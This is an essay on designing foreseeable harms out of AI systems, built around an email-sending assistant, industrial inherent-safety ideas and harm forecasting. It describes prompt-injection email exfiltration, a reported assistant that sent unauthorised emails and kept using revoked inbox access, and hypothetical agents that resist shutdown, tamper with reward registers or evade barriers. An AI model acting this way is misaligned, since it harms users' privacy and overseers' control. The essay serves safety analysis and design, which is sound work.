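# Removing Foreseeable Harms from AI Systems by Redesign

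## Forecasting a harm and designing it out

Designing out a harm means changing a product so that the harm can no longer happen in the way somebody predicted. Chemical engineers developed the idea in the 1970s for plants that held large amounts of flammable liquid. AI developers can try the same thing because they can alter the systems they build. It is less clear how well this works, because they do not fully understand much of what they can alter.

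### An assistant that reads and sends email

Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, can connect to a user's Gmail account. According to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, an early version could search the user's email and answer questions about it, but could not create or modify messages. In August 2026, Anthropic added the ability to send, reply to and forward email, and users can choose whether Claude has to ask first, as Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. In *Agentic Email*, Fowler (2026) had heard of a number of people who set up something similar themselves, letting an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) read all their email and answer some of it without them.

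Somebody could easily predict that an assistant of this kind will pass private mail to a stranger. The assistant handles private messages and also reads whatever strangers write to the user, and a stranger's message can contain text that the model treats as an instruction (security researchers call this prompt injection). Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, described such an attack on a different assistant. One hostile message exposed the content of dozens of others, including financial and medical ones, by a route other than sending email.

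A developer can respond by estimating how often the leak will happen. If, hypothetically, one task in a million ends in a leak and users set ten million tasks a day, the developer should expect ten leaks a day. The developer can then ask whether that rate is tolerable, or whether it would be with a filter that catches nine of the ten. Alternatively, the developer can remove the system's ability to send email, which prevents leaks by that route and makes it unnecessary to estimate their rate. The early Gmail connection could not send email, though Anthropic may have left that ability out for other reasons.

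Here, *harm* means actual damage to people, property, rights or institutions, such as when a stranger reads a user's medical letters. The damage need not be catastrophic. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research on privacy and bias belongs to AI safety as much as research on catastrophes. A *hazard* is a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. In the email case, the hazard is the combination of private mail, text from strangers and a way to send information out.

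A hazard can exist for a long time without causing harm. The OECD's public monitor sorts reports about AI into incidents and hazards. When Claude gained the ability to send emails from Gmail, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) listed unauthorised email as a potential risk and recorded no actual incident. Five days later, OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) reported that another company's assistant had sent emails without users' consent during private testing and kept accessing inboxes after it had lost permission. Both summaries are machine-written, so the details deserve some caution. Whether an unwanted email amounts to harm depends on its contents, but in the Instinct case the hazard had at least led to unauthorised emails being sent.

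A harm is *foreseeable* if, with reasonable effort, somebody could describe in advance what kind of harm it would be and how it would happen. They don't need to predict when it will happen or who will be harmed. The email leak clearly meets this definition. Many harms won't, and engineers in older fields accept this. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) treats it as inevitable that some hazards will be discovered only once a system is running, through near misses or accidents.

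A *forecast* is an estimate of how likely a harm is, given a stated design and use. If either changes, the forecast may no longer hold. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page on its Google Workspace connectors, the assistant could see that an email had an attachment but could not read it. It can now open attachments of up to about 12 megabytes. Although the product has the same name, anyone who had forecast the damage from a leak under the older design would need to make a new forecast.

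*Redesign* is a change to the system's own data, training, architecture, permissions or place of use. It counts as *elimination* if the hazard no longer exists afterwards. Removing the assistant's send function eliminates the hazard of leaks by outgoing email, but data can still leak in other ways, as the attack that Willison described shows. A claim of elimination is therefore of little use unless it specifies the hazard. *Mitigation* makes the harm rarer or milder while the hazard remains. For example, a leak would expose less if the assistant could read only the last month's mail. A *safeguard* is an added part, such as a filter or monitor, that must work each time the hazard appears.

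Claude's present design relies on safeguards. By default, the assistant asks for the user's approval before sending each email. In a setting called Auto mode, it can send email without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns in *Use Google Workspace connectors* that the check "can miss risky actions". What it misses is part of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all the changes. A developer has to defend this remaining risk in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Users can eliminate the residual risk from outgoing email by switching the tool off.

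Because single safeguards fail, developers increasingly combine several, a strategy that the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If two checks each miss one leak in a hundred and their failures are independent, together they miss only one in ten thousand. Independence is doubtful when both checks are language models, because a message that gets past one may well get past the other.

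### "What you don't have, can't leak"

The preference for elimination over safeguards owes most to Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. In 1974 a cloud of vapour exploded at a plant at Flixborough in England that oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. As Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants*, plants of this type convert little of the raw material on each pass, so most of it has to be recirculated, and the equipment holds a large stock of liquid under pressure, above its normal boiling point. If the liquid escapes, it turns to vapour and spray.

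In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd have no doubt that the explosion was mainly caused by the poor engineering of a bypass. They add that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable liquid, or kept it below its boiling point. An investigator who looked only for the cause would recommend better bypasses, but the next plant could still leak from somewhere else. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, Kletz argued that the best way to make the plant safer was to convert more of the liquid on each pass, so that the plant held less of it. He summarized the argument in the title of his 1978 article, "What you Don't Have, Can't Leak".

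The same distinction applies to the email assistant. A hostile message causes a particular leak, and a developer can block such messages one at a time. The assistant's ability to send email is part of the hazard, and it is present for every message, including those not yet written.

Kletz recommended three alternatives to eliminating a dangerous material: using less of it, replacing it with something safer, or keeping it in a less dangerous form. In one of his examples, some waterworks control the acidity of drinking water with sulphuric acid. Carbon dioxide does the same job, and operators cannot overdose the water with it because the excess will not dissolve. He also cited the 1984 leak of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, at Bhopal in India, which he thought drew attention to how many dangerous materials companies store for convenience rather than out of necessity. Many companies cut their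 stocks drastically afterwards.

He also warned that none of his suggestions works in every case (they are "aims, not panaceas") and that an inherently safer design does not guarantee complete safety. Ultraviolet light, for example, can harden a coating without any flammable solvent, but the light is itself dangerous in the wrong place. Sometimes the dangerous property is also the useful one. Petrol is useful because it burns, and some people want an assistant because it can answer their mail.

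Workplace safety has a ranking that embodies the same preference, the hierarchy of controls. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American public health agency, gives five steps, from most to least effective in general:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The assistant cannot send.
2. Substitution puts something safer in its place. The assistant writes drafts, and the user sends them from the ordinary mail program.
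3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people. Software refuses any address outside the user's contacts.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. An employer trains staff to read each message before they approve it.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves or a hard hat, protects the person whom the hazard reaches.

The email examples are not the CDC's, and the one for the bottom level fits only loosely. The closest equivalent to a hard hat is probably encrypting the most sensitive messages, so that a thief can't read them if they leak. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) writes risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, although the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. It gives encryption and protective clothing as examples of measures that reduce vulnerability, which leave the hazard as large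 as before.

The upper steps come first because the lower ones depend on someone or something working every time. The upper steps control exposure "without significant human interaction", in the CDC's words, while protective equipment helps only when workers use it correctly and consistently. Kletz gives an example from fire protection that covers machines as well as people. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive and needs no switching on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not burn avoids both problems.

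"Every time" is a hard standard at scale. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines: a system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so that 99.99% reliability is four nines. They hold that no real system reaches total reliability. Four nines sounds excellent, yet a safeguard that reliable would still fail a thousand times a day if ten million hostile messages a day put it to the test. An approval request has the further weakness that a tired person has to read it.

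The hierarchy is not an absolute rule. The CDC advises employers to compare the new risks of a substitute with the original ones. It also observes that elimination and substitution may be simplest and cheapest while a process is being designed, but can be the hardest steps to introduce into an existing process. This is only partly true of AI systems, depending on which part has to change.

### What there is to change in an AI system

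A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues describe how developers make one in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text. In *pre-training*, the model processes this text, typically by predicting what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in *post-training*. They train it further on chosen examples, or reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, and alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Developers choose the data, the objective and the rewards, and test the model to find out how it behaves.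 They never write its behaviour as a list of instructions, so there is no line of code they could correct to change what the model does with a medical letter.

The model is only one component of what people use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, content processing, web access and other software. The candidates for redesign therefore run from the training text to the customer:

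| What can change | What it is | A change in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and examples from which the model learns | Add examples in which an assistant ignores instructions inside a received message |
| Training objective | What the training rewards and penalises | Penalise any attempt to send private text to an unknown address |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Edit them directly, or put a different model in the product |
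| Surrounding software | Filters, monitors, interfaces, and code that lets the model plan and act | Check outgoing mail before it leaves |
| Permissions | The data and tools that the system can reach | Withdraw the send function |
| Users and uses | Who has the system, and for what | Keep it away from accounts with confidential mail |

These changes differ greatly in how much work they take and how well developers can predict their effects. Withdrawing the send function is a small software change, even years after launch, and an engineer can inspect the result. Repeating the general training with different data is a huge undertaking. Changing the objective takes less work than that, but it affects the model's behaviour only through the weights, so developers have to test the model to see what changed. Even so, most research on preventing harm from current systems targets the development of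 the model, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini note: filtering its data, trying new architectures, adjusting it in post-training. There is a good reason for this focus, because many harms don't come from a separate function that developers could remove. For example, a model's ability to give bad medical advice is hard to separate from its ability to give medical advice at all.

Any proposal to design a harm out of an AI system raises the questions of whether being able to change the system helps anyone predict what it will do, and whether predicting a harm helps anyone remove it.

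## Whether being able to change a system makes it predictable

A chemical engineer who halves the stock of flammable liquid in a plant knows that at most half as much can escape in an accident, even without knowing which pipe will fail. AI developers might hope for the same kind of knowledge, since they choose a system's data, training and tools. But they don't write its behaviour, so it is unclear how much of it their choices let them foresee. Most arguments about this concern hypothetical machines far more capable than people, because those would be the hardest to forecast, but many also apply to an email assistant.

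### Three grounds for a forecast

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers the hardest case for prediction, a machine that reasons far better than any person. His "orthogonality thesis" is that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goal (a goal that it pursues for its own sake) could be. A brilliant machine might only want to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Its intelligence therefore gives no clue to its goal, but Bostrom thinks a forecaster has at least three other grounds for predicting what it will do.

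One basis for predicting a machine's behavior is the competence of its designers. This works only if they can build the machine so that it stably pursues the goal they set. A forecaster can then predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent machine will do so more resourcefully. The same approach could work even for a machine that nobody has built yet, if the forecaster has some idea of who will build it and what they will want.

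A system's motives might also be predictable if it inherits them from a person. If engineers copied a human brain in fine detail and ran the copy on a computer, the copy might keep the person's motives, perhaps even after upgrades had made it superintelligent. Bostrom advises caution, because the copying or the upgrades could easily corrupt those motives.

The last ground for prediction, convergent instrumental reasons, requires no detailed knowledge of a machine's final goal, because some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. A machine can usually do more for a long-term goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, reasons better, and controls better technology and more resources. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents would pursue these aims, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise the reasons for them.

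Only the first ground for prediction depends on the designer's choice of what the machine should pursue. With inheritance, the designer chooses to copy a person and which person to copy, but doesn't write the motives, which come with the copy. Convergent reasons hold across a wide range of goals, so replacing one goal in that range with another doesn't change the forecast.

Bostrom also thinks convergent reasons make a superintelligence's intermediate aims predictable but not its specific actions, because it might find ways to gain resources that no human would think of. These reasons therefore suggest what kind of harm to expect, but they are little help in predicting how it would happen.

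The power to change a system should help most with the first ground, but Bostrom's later work is pessimistic here. An analysis of his 2014 book from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, discusses the "careful programming objection", which holds that people will write the machine's goals and so could presumably write harmless ones. The analysis presents Bostrom's answer as a series of failed repairs. Programmers tell a machine to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. They then forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, and it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Each repair blocks the harm just described but leaves in place the goal that produced it.

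The example is cartoonish, and the same analysis mentions critics who think it assumes a style of AI that nobody has to build. Today's language models can explain why a paralysed grin isn't what anyone meant. Bostrom replies that a machine could understand what its programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote. Whether or not that is likely, the repairs have the same weakness as a better bypass at Flixborough, because each deals with only one cause.

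### What the forecast assumes about the design

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the convergence argument some years earlier and in stronger terms. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, which it defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". "Of any design" suggests that the designer's choices hardly matter, but the definition makes the forecast conditional on them.

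*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot with a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if somebody unplugs it. Stopping that person is then worth 1,000 games, and nothing in the function counts against hurting them. A designer could add a penalty of 2,000 for resisting. Resistance would then be worth 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, compared with 0 for accepting the unplugging, so the robot would accept it. But if the robot later improves and expects 3,000 wins, resistance is worth 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000, and the robot resists again. The penalty counteracts the robot's drive to keep running only while the robot expects fewer than 2,000 more wins.

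Omohundro expects the drives to do harm on balance unless designers include prosocial terms in the utility function, and he also wants laws and enforcement. He has little faith in barriers. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of his talk on the paper, he considers stopping a system from improving itself by denying it access to its own code. He argues that if self-improvement served its goals, a capable system would try to get around the barrier, for instance by building a second agent to run the improved version.

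The talk also gives a simpler example of how much can depend on a detail. A chess robot will have an internal register that counts its wins. If the designer rewards a high number in the register, the robot can do best by increasing the number without playing. Omohundro thinks rewarding actual wins removes the problem. Robots designed in these two ways might behave identically in every test until one of them found a way to change the register.

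Omohundro and Bostrom both reason about a single agent that pursues goals in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that this model began as an idealisation of human decision-making, and that such agents are a small part of the space of possible intelligent systems. One of his examples is Google's translation system, which takes in a sentence and returns a translation. However intelligent such a system became, it would have no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, so it would gain nothing from a second data centre or from staying switched on afterwards.

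Drexler derives this result from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with a small goal that is soon finished, whereas the convergent aims are useful only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. He proposes building broad capability from many bounded services, some of which could propose actions while others criticise them. Even if each service were perfectly rational in the economist's sense, the collection wouldn't have to maximise any single utility function.

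It is not obvious that a small goal stays small. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. It can never be quite certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for more tests, as long as this costs it nothing and it has nothing better to do. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, each test halves the remaining chance, and success is worth 1. Then test number $k$ is worth

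$$\frac{0.01}{2^{k}}$$

This is never zero, so the agent never stops. If each test carries a penalty of 0.0001, the sixth is still worthwhile (about 0.00016) and the seventh is not (about 0.00008), so the agent stops after six. The penalty therefore matters more than the number of paperclips. Drexler's case for bounded tasks does assume such a penalty, which designers apply to the resources the system uses and to side effects that people care about.

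Whether Drexler's argument makes actual systems more predictable depends on what developers build. He meant the services model partly as a description of AI development in 2019, when translation was a good example. Developers have since put translation, programming and medical advice into single models and given those models tools that act in the world. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into an agent, or that agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally. He also gives the example of a learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

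### What a checker can decide

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim that predictability depends on the choice of design. A property of a program is *behavioural* if it depends only on what the program does, not on how it is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

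"Never emails a stranger" is such a property. The proof for this case uses an older result, that no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program eventually halts:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could take any program and correctly report whether it ever emails a stranger.
2. Take any program $M$ and any input $x$. Write a new program $R$ that first runs $M$ on $x$, with no access to email. If $M$ halts, $R$ sends one email to a stranger.
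3. $R$ emails a stranger if $M$ halts on $x$, and otherwise never does.
4. The checker's verdict on $R$ would therefore settle whether $M$ halts on $x$. No procedure can settle that for every $M$ and $x$, so the checker cannot exist.

The general proof replaces the email with whatever behaviour separates programs that have the property from programs that lack it.

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in 2021, using the example of a program that starts hurting people if another program halts. In the forum essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same argument applies to calculators. No procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, but this has caused calculator makers little trouble. The theorem concerns all programs, and a manufacturer is responsible for only the one it chooses.

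One way to choose well is to write in a language in which the troublesome programs are impossible. In an invented language for sorting email, for example, a program is a list of rules, each of which looks for a word in a message and then files the message, flags it or sends a reply. Replies can go only to addresses on a fixed list of contacts, so no program can email a stranger. The only loop goes once through the messages that were in the inbox at the start, so every program halts. With 200 messages and 15 rules, it halts after at most 200 × 15 = 3,000 rule checks. The software that translates the rules into machine instructions can guarantee both properties by rejecting anything outside the language. But the language also excludes harmless and useful programs, such as one that answers a new customer.

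The Linux operating system takes a similar approach to small programs that users load into its kernel. A verifier rejects any program that it cannot show will finish, including some that would have finished.

A guarantee that every program halts is weaker than it may seem. In a language with this guarantee, a program could still accept a whole number $n$ of any size, simulate a program from an unrestricted language for $n$ steps, and email a stranger if the simulated program has halted by then. Deciding whether any value of $n$ would trigger the email means deciding whether the simulated program ever halts, which is the halting problem. The designer therefore has to build the property that matters into the language, because guaranteeing a different property may not guarantee it.

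A trained network might appear to get the benefit for free. One pass through a language model takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. Its input has a maximum length, so a checker could in principle try every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and a message of 1,000 fragments there are

$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}$$

possible messages. Nor does the form of the network exclude the bad outputs. The email language has no way to express a stranger's address, but a language model can produce any text, and training only makes some texts more likely than others.

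Even the guarantee of halting can disappear. Agent software typically runs a model in a loop and lets it read and write an outside memory. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 paper in which Schuurmans showed that language models with added memory are computationally universal, meaning they can carry out any computation that a computer can. A developer can restore the guarantee by choosing to cap the number of steps.

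Drexler suggests that developers can know a good deal about what information a network lacks, even if they have no idea how it represents the information it has. Information that was absent from everything the network received, in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs. The limits are fuzzy because a network can infer things from the data it receives, but no network could infer a Wikipedia article from physics data that contained no language. Likewise, developers don't have to study an assistant's weights to know that it won't leak medical letters it has never had access to.

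### Whether safety requires prediction first

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a restricted design can escape the theorem, but they doubt that anybody knows how to restrict a highly intelligent system in the right way. Their main claim is that prediction comes before alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose values match those of humans. Knowing that a system has the right values means knowing what it will work towards, so nobody could confirm that its values are right without being able to predict what it will work towards.

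An obvious objection uses AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A spectator cannot name its next move but can be confident that the move will bring it closer to winning, because winning is its goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how anyone would know a system's goal. If a goal is only a summary of what the system tends to do, the objection is circular. If the system learned its goal in training, its behaviour during training may mislead observers about what that goal is. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth and later, once it has access to paint, starts painting the ground red. Wiring the goal in directly would settle the matter, but they regard this as a technological fantasy for the kinds of system that seem most likely to reach general intelligence.

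Another reply is that a designer needs only to bound the system's behaviour, not predict it fully. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that predicting every output would defeat the purpose of having the system. They define the problem as predicting whether its outcomes fall within some target set, such as those in which it doesn't lie to its operators. That is already a bound, so the dispute is about whether anyone could establish one.

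They argue that nobody could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system's choices will stay within the target set. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. If a fairly simple procedure could make the prediction, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and know the result in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They concede that this doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts, since people often predict their own choices with high confidence. For example, someone can be fairly sure, without thinking hard, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

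The argument also doesn't apply to bounds that don't depend on deliberation. An assistant without a send function cannot email a stranger, whatever it decides. The assistant could know this about itself and still not know what it will decide. Inspecting its permissions therefore establishes a bound without predicting any choice, so the supposed contradiction doesn't arise. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is stronger when the harm lies in the content of a useful output, such as medical advice, because the developer then has to know, at least roughly, what the model will tell patients.

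They also have two worries about probabilistic forecasts. First, they want a proven margin of error but know of no reliable method that provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent, which is a fair complaint. Second, they take the good regulator theorem to mean that anything that controls a system must match its structure, so a controller for a dangerous AI might be just as dangerous. This conclusion seems too strong, because the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and a designer may settle for less. For example, a fuse keeps a kettle's current below a limit without containing a model of the kettle.

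Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, ties unpredictability more closely to capability. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), he argues by contradiction that a person cannot predict every decision of a more intelligent system. If the person could, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system.

Predicting what a system will do doesn't require matching its intelligence, because developers can copy what they build. Somebody who has a model's weights can run a second copy on the same input, with the same random choices, and see what the first will do. But they need the input, and they can't know in advance what a stranger will email the model tomorrow, for example. Yampolskiy's conclusion also concerns only exact actions, and he allows that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. Programmers have long written chess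 programs that play better than they do, and they can predict that they will lose to these programs even though they can't predict the moves.

### When the design keeps changing

John Downer, who studies how engineers establish that dangerous technologies are safe, gives a reason to think that being able to change a system can make it less predictable. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he asks how anyone can know that airliners are as reliable as they are. Regulators expect a critical system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so manufacturers can't demonstrate this reliability by testing an aircraft before it enters service.

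Downer answers that airliner designs change very little. A new model is so similar to its predecessors that decades of flying and the lessons of earlier crashes count as evidence about it. Much of that evidence would not apply to a radically new design, even if it were better in every respect that engineers could calculate. The de Havilland Comet, for example, was the first jet airliner in commercial service, and two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators blamed metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin, which had set in far sooner than the manufacturer's tests suggested.

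AI developers revise their products, including the Gmail assistant, much faster than this. When a developer retrains a model, any of its weights can shift, so a year without incidents under the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. The more the model changed, the weaker the evidence, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell how much changed.

Revising a system can still improve it. Airliners became reliable partly because engineers altered them after accidents, and a developer who never revised a model would have to live with every fault in it. But a track record is evidence about the design that was in use at the time, so it may not hold after a revision. Developers can still rely on what they know about a system's structure after any revision that leaves the structure alone. For example, a developer who retrains the model behind an assistant with no send function will have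 to find out again how it handles rude customers, ambiguous requests and hostile messages, but will know without testing that it still can't send email. If the developer later adds a send function, they will lose that certainty and have to depend on experience with a model that may change again next month.

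## Turning a forecast into a design requirement

A developer who learns that an email assistant will leak private mail ten times a day knows how serious the problem is, but not what to change. The leaks might come from hostile messages, from a model that confuses two contacts with the same first name, or from users who approve drafts without reading them. Each cause requires a different change, and any mix of them could produce ten leaks a day. To choose a change, the developer needs to know how often the harm would happen under each design they could build.

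### Forecasts that depend on the design

Researchers who study cause and effect write this kind of forecast in a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid do(\text{design}))$$

This is the probability of harm if somebody set the design to a given value. It can differ from $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{design})$, the rate of harm among systems that happen to have that design.

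Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful users of the email assistant have 10 leaks per million tasks when it sends email without asking, and 5 when it asks for approval first. Careless users have 100 without approval and 50 with it. If all the careful users keep the approval requests and all the careless ones switch them off, the developer will record 5 leaks per million tasks with approval and 100 without. The developer might conclude that compulsory approval would cut careless users' leaks by 95%, when it would only halve them. This comparison combines the effect of the approval requests with the difference between careful and careless users. The developer could separate the two by choosing at random which users get the requests.

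A forecast also becomes more useful when it divides the harm by cause. Suppose a developer expects 100 harms a year from the present design, 70 of them through hostile messages. A change that blocks 90% of that cause prevents 63 harms and leaves 37. If the change also creates 5 new harms, perhaps because the assistant now holds back some urgent mail, the total is

$$100 - 0.9 \times 70 + 5 = 42$$

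The developer can compare this with other designs. For example, a general filter that stops half of all harms, whatever their cause, leaves 50, so the narrower change is better. But if hostile messages cause only 40 of the 100 harms, the narrower change leaves 100 − 36 + 5 = 69, and the filter is better. Since the better design can change while the total stays at 100, it makes sense for the developer to check the share due to each cause before refining the total.

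### Asking experts about safeguards

Experts can forecast the effects of changes that nobody has made yet, if someone describes the changes to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises one such study from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028.

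The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Going by these medians, the safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

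This comes close to a forecast of $P(\text{harm} \mid do(\text{design}))$, because the experts held the dangerous capability fixed and varied the safeguards. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* varies the capability instead. It estimates that the annual chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI both enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza and had a significant effect in a study of operational risk. That increase is a reason to act, but it doesn't help anyone choose among possible responses.

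Even the 0.4% figure is far from a specification. "Measures against jailbreaks" could mean many things, and the estimate depends on how well the experts imagined them working. The figure also covers both safeguards together, and an AI company controls only one. A company would need a separate forecast to know what its own measures would achieve without a screening law.

The numbers are also open to doubt. The experts thought the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that their baseline of 0.3% was much too low. The sample may also be unusual. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*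 reports that only 3% of the 1,500 experts invited completed the survey, perhaps because the institute warned them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work.

### Extrapolating from small tests

Developers can also estimate some rates by testing the model itself. But a company might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions, so a harmful answer that never appears in the test may appear many times in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) describes a method for predicting such answers. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Claude models.

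The method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. It may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can measure this for every query in a test, even if the test produced no harmful answer, and find the queries that come closest to producing one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries in a fairly regular way:

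$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

Here only one query in $n$ has an elicitation probability of at least $Q(n)$, and the researchers fit the positive numbers $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. According to the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get a harmful answer about 2% of the time ($10^{-1.69} \approx 0.02$), compared with 0.1% for the worst query in a test of 1,000.

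A model can also be risky without any single bad query. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{100{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed by far more, making the average error a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a developer feel safe. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

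To get these figures, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. A smaller experiment with sampled answers gave similarly encouraging results. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may poorly predict what it does in real tasks.

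A developer could compare designs by running the method on a model before and after a change, with the same queries. The worst queries would also suggest what to work on. But the method doesn't show why the model complies with them, so it isn't enough to decide whether to retrain the model, filter its answers or restrict who can use it.

Its main assumption is that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use. This might hold for ordinary customers, but attackers adapt to the model, and people find new uses for a more capable one. The experiments also involved "deployments" at most a thousand times larger than the tests. The researchers think the method would extend to billions of queries, and they may well be right, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation.

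### When a warning prevents the harm

If a developer acts on a forecast, nobody may ever find out whether it was right. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten leaks a day through outgoing email, and the developer removes the assistant's send function. No email leaks follow, but that isn't evidence against the forecast, which was about a design no longer in use. Social scientists call such a prediction self-defeating, because making it helps prevent what it predicts.

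Self-defeating forecasts can make a good forecaster look bad. A forecaster might issue 20 warnings, 12 of which would come true if nobody acted. Developers act on the 10 with the best evidence and prevent 9 of the 12 harms. The other 3 happen. Someone who counts only the harms that happened will conclude that the forecaster was right 3 times out of 20. Leaving out the 10 warnings that developers acted on gives 3 out of 10, which is still half the true rate of 12 out of 20.

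Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving a number for each design under consideration, so that events can test the forecast for the design the developer builds. But for rare harms, a single year of events barely tests a forecast. A year without a major epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.75% if it is 1.25%, so it barely favours one estimate over the other. Jones and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating their deployments, which let them check every forecast without exposing anyone to the harm.

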